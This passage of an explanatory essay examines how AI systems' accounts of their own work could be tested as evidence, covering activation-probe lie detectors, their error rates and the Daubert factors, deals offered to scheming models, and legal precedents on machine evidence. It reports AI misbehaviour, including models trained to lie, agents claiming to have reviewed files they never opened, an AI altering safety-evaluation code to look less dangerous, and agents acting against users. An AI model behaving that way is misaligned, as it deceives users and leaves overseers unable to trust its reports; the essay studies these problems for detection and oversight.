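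Other critics focused on the wording. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments" and gave a mercury thermometer as an example. The American Association for Justice (2026), a trial lawyers' group, pointed out that a mercury thermometer doesn't produce machine-generated evidence. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some commenters also worried that lawyers would treat the rule as permission to use AI output without hiring an expert.

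The committee responded with a narrower draft covering only "artificial intelligence". It would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether its output can be reproduced.

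The committee did not publish this draft for comment. In May 2026, it decided to consult technical experts and practicing lawyers in the fall. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* described the October meeting as an opportunity to consider whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The published version is therefore no longer under consideration, and the revised one may be dropped too. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

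The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin thinks the gap is real but narrow. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that experts already must show that their AI tools are reliable, and he proposes using the hearsay rules for other witnesses.

### When the interrogation is the technique

The other way to apply expert standards is to treat a person as the expert and the interrogation as their technique. An investigator might testify, "I asked the agent whether it had lied, and a probe flagged its answer." This is more useful for evaluating AI reports because a model's reliability varies from one question to the next, but an interrogation can follow a fixed procedure, and researchers can measure how often that procedure is wrong. A lawyer can also cross-examine the investigator about the procedure.

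Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe, which reads a model's activations as the model answers that question, is a good example to test against the five *Daubert* factors.

The probe does well on the first factor, testing. The researchers' tests could have shown that it didn't work, and they did show that it worked much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

However, the tests did not cover false confessions. When building the training data, the researchers discarded conversations in which an honest model falsely confessed to lying, so the probe had no examples of this behavior, even though earlier experiments showed that honest models often give in to accusations. An investigator would need to test separately how the probe scores a false confession.

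Peer review and publication matter because they let other people find mistakes. The code for the earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reads the model's original answer instead of a follow-up, was public, so Cooney and colleagues could find the threshold error described above. For an investigator, access to the code and data may be more useful than a journal's approval.

The error rate is complicated enough to need its own calculation, which follows below.

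The probe does poorly on the fourth factor, standards. An examiner has to choose how to word the question, which layer of the model to read, what kind of classifier to use and where to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues searched for good settings on a separate set of lies, but other examiners don't have to use those settings. An examiner who tries 20 combinations on a disputed report will probably find one that flags it. To prevent this, the examiner should choose the settings before looking at the report and record every run.

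The last factor is general acceptance. Even Cooney and colleagues don't think current detectors can support confident claims about a model's beliefs. If other specialists agree, the probe would fail the *Frye* test as proof of a lie. It might still justify further investigation, as a failed polygraph can.

### What a flag means

*Daubert* refers to a technique's error rate in the singular, but a lie detector has two error rates, the share of lies it misses and the share of honest answers it flags. According to the corrected figures, the earlier probe caught 73.2% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest answers.

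Suppose an examiner uses this probe on 100,000 reports, of which 1 in 100 is a lie. The probe flags 732 of the 1,000 lies and 990 of the 99,000 honest reports, so about 43% of its 1,722 flags are correct. Of the 98,278 reports that pass, 268 (about 0.3%) are lies.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is 73.2, which is very strong evidence. Even so, most of the flagged reports are honest, because there were so many more honest reports to begin with. The results depend heavily on how common lies are:

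| Share of reports that are lies | Chance of a lie after a flag | Chance of a lie after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.03% |

The 0.3% chance of a lie after a pass is low partly because the chance was only 1% before the test. The probe still missed 268 lies, more than a quarter of the total. If one undetected lie could do serious damage, an examiner should pay more attention to those misses than to the low percentage.

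The correction to the published figure mainly affects how reassuring a pass is. With the original catch rate of 96%, a flag would have meant a 49% chance of a lie, close to the corrected 43%, but the probe would have missed 40 lies instead of 268.

The false positive rate has a much larger effect on the chance that a flagged report is a lie. The researchers set the threshold using answers to ordinary chatbot requests, and the probe may respond quite differently to an agent's honest report about a failed job. If it flagged 5% of such reports instead of 1%, that chance would be only 13%.

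Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the expert's testimony, so a flag doesn't have to make a lie more likely than not. An investigator could reliably testify that a flag raised the chance of a lie from 1% to 43%, but testifying that the model had lied would go well beyond what the method can show.

### Mice and model organisms

These calculations assume that the error rates from the test also apply to the report in question. Model organisms have the same role in this research as the mice did in *Joiner*. Researchers can give a model organism a known secret, but the result has to carry over to a different model that may have learned to lie in a different way.

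A probe's weights suit only one model, because the same position in another model's list of activations may represent something else. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for each model, and even for each organism made from the same original model. An error rate measured on one model is evidence about the method in general, but a new probe for another model will have its own error rate. Cooney and colleagues cite a study in which probes like the earlier one performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

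The other obstacle is that a probe can catch some kinds of lies more often than others, so its overall catch rate depends on the mix of lies in the test. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the lies a model tells on instruction and 20% of the lies it learned to tell in training. If 80% of the test lies are the instructed kind, the overall catch rate is 76%. If only 20% of the lies in real use are of that kind, the same probe catches 34%.

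The newer probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues detected between 5% and 94% of lies, depending on the model organism.

We can estimate how much this matters for the two probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained lies. From the definition of balanced accuracy, it follows that

share of lies caught − share of honest answers flagged = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Their version of the earlier probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained lies, so the share of lies it flags is 4 percentage points higher than the share of honest answers it flags. If it flagged 1% of honest answers, it would catch 5% of lies. If 1 report in 100 were a lie, a flagged report would have about a 5% chance of being a lie, instead of 43%.

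The "Did you lie?" probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so the share of lies it catches is 30 percentage points higher than the share of honest answers it flags. Assuming 1% of answers are lies, if the probe caught 31% of lies and flagged 1% of honest answers, a flagged answer would have a 24% chance of being a lie. If it caught 50% and flagged 20%, that chance would be only about 2.5%. An examiner who knows only the balanced accuracy therefore can't tell how likely a flagged answer is to be a lie.

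Even the figures for trained lies may not apply to a model that nobody trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that lies from the models they trained to lie may still resemble lies told on instruction. They add that real deception could arise at any stage of training and look different in a model's activations.

This objection could be raised against any test, since none matches real use exactly. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs to people who weren't in the trial, but they have some understanding of how patients differ and which differences matter. Researchers don't yet know which differences between lies affect a probe's accuracy, so they can't say how far a test result should generalize.

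### A witness that changes every few months

A forensic laboratory can validate a DNA test and use it for years, because human DNA doesn't change in ways that would affect the test. But AI developers replace their models every few months and may adjust them in between, so by the time researchers publish an error rate, many users may have moved on to a newer model.

It would help to report the error rate for a specific version of the AI system. The examiner would record which trained values, instructions and surrounding software produced the disputed report, along with the probe's weights and threshold. If the developer has kept that version, the examiner can test the probe on it months later.

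Each new version then needs its own test, and a small one won't be enough. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent honest reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%. So an examiner needs about 300 honest reports with no false positives to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000. The reports also need to come from different tasks, because 300 copies of one report would mostly test the same thing.

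A computer can generate that many reports fairly easily. Getting access to the model is harder. Someone outside the company usually can't read the activations of a closed model, and may not know when it has changed. The developer can run the tests, but it has an interest in the outcome. The redrafted Rule 707 would have had judges consider whether opponents and independent evaluators could get access, for example through research licenses. A developer could offer something similar for lie detectors by keeping old versions and letting an outside laboratory test them.

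Retesting works best for lies told on instruction, because the examiner can instruct the exact version in question to lie. To test for trained lies, the examiner has to train a new model organism from that version, which changes it. The examiner can then measure how well the method works on the altered copies, but has to assume that the original would behave like them. The training can also fail. Cooney and colleagues had to drop one organism based on Qwen 3.5 because it didn't lie consistently enough to produce the data they needed, although they could use the same secret with Qwen 3.6.

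Versioning and retesting therefore deal fairly well with updates, but they don't solve unfamiliar lies. An examiner who reports an error rate should name the model version, the threshold, and the kinds of lie and honest report tested. If the model might have learned to lie in some other way, the examiner should say that the error rate for those lies is unknown.

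## Oaths, penalties and the people behind the model

An error rate helps an examiner decide how far to trust an interrogation, but it doesn't give the model a reason to tell the truth. Courts try to give human witnesses reasons by having them swear an oath, threatening them with prison if they lie, and questioning them in front of people who may never trust them again. Without these pressures, a lawyer could still expose a lie, but the prospect of exposure would deter lying much less.

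### What a witness has to lose

*Beyond the Witness* (Cheng and Nunn, 2019) notes that the oath originally relied on the threat of divine retribution. Today it mainly reminds witnesses that their answers have consequences, and makes it hard for them to claim later that they were joking or playing a part. The closest equivalent for a model is an instruction to be honest, which may help only a little, as it did with the suspects that Prasanna and colleagues questioned.

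The threat of a perjury charge works because the person tempted to lie is the one who would go to prison. A copy of a model usually stops running when its task ends, so if the developer discovers a lie and retrains the model, the retraining affects later copies. It may make them more honest, but the experiments with lie detectors showed that it can also teach them which lies go unnoticed. Perjury is also hard to prove because the prosecutor has to show that the witness didn't believe the statement, and researchers have the same difficulty with models.

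A witness who lies may lose the trust of colleagues and neighbors, while a model's record of false reports mostly harms the company that sells it. The company can respond by fixing the problem or by hiding it.

Witnesses also have to stand behind what they say. Roth cites a theory that asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth, and quotes President Eisenhower's remark that an accuser must "come up in front". Roth doubts that jurors would learn anything from making a machine take an oath or face the defendant, unless it were programmed to show signs of nervousness such as sweating. But Roth suggests that courts might let lawyers question machines that can answer, to clear up ambiguities, pose hypothetical cases or ask about inconsistencies, none of which requires the witness to fear anything.

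### Paying for the truth

Some AI safety researchers want to give models a reason to be truthful by offering them deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, is about AIs that have goals in conflict with their developers' but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The developers would offer such an AI compensation for helping make future AIs safe, for example by revealing its hidden goals. It might accept if it expected its developers to replace it soon anyway.

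The confessions that Barak and colleagues trained a model to write also earned a reward, but the model received it during training and didn't have to trust a promise. A deal offers a reward later, so the model has to expect the developer to provide it.

Suppose a model values keeping its secret at *V*, and there is a probability *c* that the developer would discover the secret anyway. The developer offers a reward worth *R* to the model, which thinks there is a probability *q* of receiving it. If the secret is worth nothing once it is out, disclosure is the better choice when

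*qR* > (1 − *c*)*V*

If *c* is 50% and *q* is 10%, the reward has to be worth more than five times as much as the secret. If *q* rises to 80%, a reward worth about 63% as much as the secret is enough. Better detection also reduces the reward needed. This is one reason LessWrong's *Dealmaking AI*, an overview of this research, lists the AI's belief that humans could detect cheating among the usual assumptions. Another assumption is that the AI has goals that take few resources to satisfy. It isn't clear that today's models have stable goals that a reward could serve.

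A model has good reasons to doubt a promise. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. Lies such as the note researchers forged in the name of an earlier copy of R1 have produced useful evidence about models' motives, but they also give models reason to suspect that an offer of a deal is another test.

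In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes that companies state when they will be honest with their models, and that they never deceive models about deals. One suggestion is an "honesty string", fixed text that a company would include only in messages it had promised to keep truthful. Examiners could still use invented scenarios in messages without the string. The company would have to train the model to understand the string and stop anyone else from using it. A single deceptive test that included the string could make it worthless.

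Researchers disagree about how long a deal should last. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo describes a deal in which AIs agree to be safe and useful for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans compensate them later, after checking that they complied. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to trust a company to keep its word for years. Even then, an AI usually can't check whether a payment receipt is genuine.

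The examiner also has to verify what the model discloses. If a developer pays for every confession, a model with nothing to hide has a reason to make one up. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and 8 of those 10 confess to having one, but so do 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 confessions (31%) are true. If the developer pays only for convincing evidence, perhaps 6 of the 10 can provide it and 1 of the 90 fakes it. Six of the seven paid confessions are then true, but four of the hidden goals remain undisclosed.

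Those four might be willing to confess but unable to prove what they say. A reader's comment under *Making deals with early schemers* raises this problem and suggests paying for an admission, and paying more for compelling evidence. Some admissions are easy to check. In an example from Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an AI admits that it has spent weeks altering the code for safety evaluations to make itself look less dangerous. The developer can compare the code with an earlier version. The developer may have nothing to compare if a model says only that it secretly cares about something else.

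Courts have similar worries about accomplices, who often testify in return for a lighter sentence. Roth notes that Illinois judges tell jurors to view an accomplice's testimony with suspicion, and that New York doesn't allow a conviction based on it without corroborating evidence. A developer could likewise treat a confession that a model was rewarded for giving as a lead that needs support from other evidence.

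### Finding a person to question

When a machine produces the evidence, courts often look for a person who can answer for it. The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors introduced certificates in which laboratory analysts stated that a substance was cocaine, but did not call the analysts to testify. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine them. Massachusetts argued for an exception for neutral scientific tests, but the Court replied that the Constitution requires such evidence to be tested by cross-examination, however reliable it seems.

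In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst Elizabeth Rast had tested the suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her notes and report, described them to the jury, and gave his own opinion that the items were drugs. Arizona argued that he had mentioned her findings only to explain his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected this because her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, and the defendant couldn't question her. It sent the case back without deciding whether her statements were *testimonial*, which depends on whether their main purpose was related to a future prosecution.

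Someone who passes on an AI's account of its own work is in much the same position as Longoni. A manager may sincerely tell a client that an agent reviewed every file, but if the manager only read the agent's report, questioning the manager won't reveal which files the agent opened.

Cheng and Nunn think *Melendez-Diaz* gave the defendant the wrong remedy. An analyst who handles many samples won't remember one of them months later and can only repeat what is in the paperwork. They compare an artisan who makes each chair by hand with a factory that makes thousands. If a factory chair collapses, questioning one line worker usually reveals less than examining the design and the quality checks. They would therefore give the defense access to the laboratory's calibration results and written procedures, and let it submit samples whose contents it already knows.

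This approach suits AI systems well because an examiner can give an agent a hundred tasks with known results and count its false reports, without asking it about its honesty. But *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to Cheng and Nunn, objects that most evidence can't be sorted into products of a person and products of a process. The certificate in *Melendez-Diaz* reported a machine's result but also contained a chemist's personal assurance that someone had cleaned and calibrated the machine.

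An AI report is a similar mixture. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository had the same training as every other copy, but it was working from one user's instructions and one set of files. The developer could have learned from its general error rate how often such agents make false reports, but still had to look at the particular job to learn what had gone wrong this time.

### Opening up the machine

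Roth rejects treating the programmer as the real witness, because someone who builds a machine to observe events hasn't observed them and often can't predict its output. Courts likewise don't treat a professor as the author of a former student's expert opinion, even though that opinion depends partly on the professor's teaching. A programmer may still have useful information about how the machine works.

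Roth would let the other side examine the machine itself in three ways. They could run it before the trial with different inputs and assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. They could read its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) if they needed it to challenge the result. They could see its earlier outputs. If prosecutors had run a DNA program on one sample several times with different settings, they might have to disclose all the results, not just the one they wanted to use.

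The case for this is strongest when two machines give different results. In *People v. Hillary*, a New York case that Roth describes, two DNA programs gave different results on whether the defendant was a likely source of the DNA. Courts had accepted both programs as reliable. Without knowing more about how each program produced its result, the lawyers had little basis for arguing that one was better.

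*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) shows how a court can order access to source code without making a company's secrets public. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, police found a revolver along the route Pickett had fled. The DNA on it was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the state relied on the program TrueAllele, which identified Pickett as a source. A founder of the company that makes TrueAllele testified that it was reliable. The defense asked for the source code before cross-examining him, but the trial judge refused.

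The appeals court reversed that decision. It said that without the code, the defendant was "relegated to blindly accepting the company's assertions". It noted that reviewers had found serious problems in two other DNA programs, one of which had been used in thousands of prosecutions in New York and had to be withdrawn. The court ordered access to TrueAllele's code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order limiting how recipients could use them. Other defendants would first have to show a specific need for the material.

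Finding a flaw in a machine doesn't show that a particular result was wrong. Roth describes an expert who found 19,500 errors in the code of a breath-alcohol tester, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. He couldn't say with reasonable certainty that any of them had produced a false reading, and the court did not exclude the results.

A language model is harder to read than TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of human-written code, because its behavior depends mostly on billions of trained values that no one can check one by one. Running the model and comparing its outputs is usually more useful, as the replay experiments showed.

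### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin's proposal concerns witnesses who repeat what an AI told them. According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the criminal. If a person had told the officer this, the rule against *hearsay* would usually keep the testimony out. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true.

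The hearsay rule currently covers only statements by people. In a case Roth describes, a border officer typed coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labeled marker on the U.S. side of the Mexican border. An appeals court said the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it, but admitted it because a computer had.

Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI. Judges would then apply the framework they already use for people's statements, including its many exceptions for evidence worth admitting, rather than the expert standards in the proposed Rule 707.

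Those exceptions are the main difficulty. A post on the Haub Advocacy Blog points out that most of them assume a human speaker. One exception admits what people say while still shocked by a startling event, on the theory that they haven't had time to invent a lie. AI systems don't get startled, but the exception for routine business records may fit them better, since it depends more on how an organization keeps its records than on anyone's state of mind.

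Judges would also have to decide which programs count as AI. Roth opposes a broad ban on complex or opaque machines because it would exclude accurate evidence from programs such as Google Earth. Even with a clear definition, the usual way around the hearsay rule, bringing the speaker to court, might not work. A new copy of ChatGPT could answer questions there, but it might have no record of the conversation with the officer.

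The proposal suggests a sensible default outside court, which is to ask for the full conversation, including the prompts, before giving much weight to an AI's statement received secondhand. In the case against 3M, the expert's prompts revealed far more about his report than the report itself did.

### Questioning the developer

A developer's employees have most of what a model lacks as a witness. They remember last month's work, can lose their jobs or reputations, and can face perjury charges. They also have information the model may lack, such as what its graders could see, which tests it failed, and how many versions the company tried before releasing one.

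If an agent says it reviewed files it never opened, the people who trained it can say whether the graders used in training checked which files it had read. Their answers need checking too, since they may want to protect their company. They also can't necessarily explain what the model learned, because training can have effects they didn't choose.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the evaluation group METR asked for access that would let outsiders do this checking. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

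METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or copies of the environments the agents worked in, and permission to interview staff. This is close to what Roth proposed for machines in court. But METR also wants to search the training data, which may be the nearest thing a language model has to readable source code.

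Such a search could test the suggestion by Smyth and colleagues that training rewards agents for claiming to have read everything. Suppose investigators found 1,000 training runs in which an agent had left files unread. In 600 of them, the agent claimed a complete review and averaged a score of 0.8. In the other 400, it admitted the gap and averaged 0.6. The higher scores for the false claim would be good evidence about where the habit came from, although those 600 runs might have scored higher for some other reason.

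To check, investigators could remove those 600 runs, train the model again and see whether it still made the claim. METR calls this an *ablation*. It resembles a replay but changes the model's training instead of its context. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation. A nonprofit can't order a company to hand over its records as the New Jersey court did, but it could offer to work under similar limits, which would give a company worried about its trade secrets less reason to refuse.
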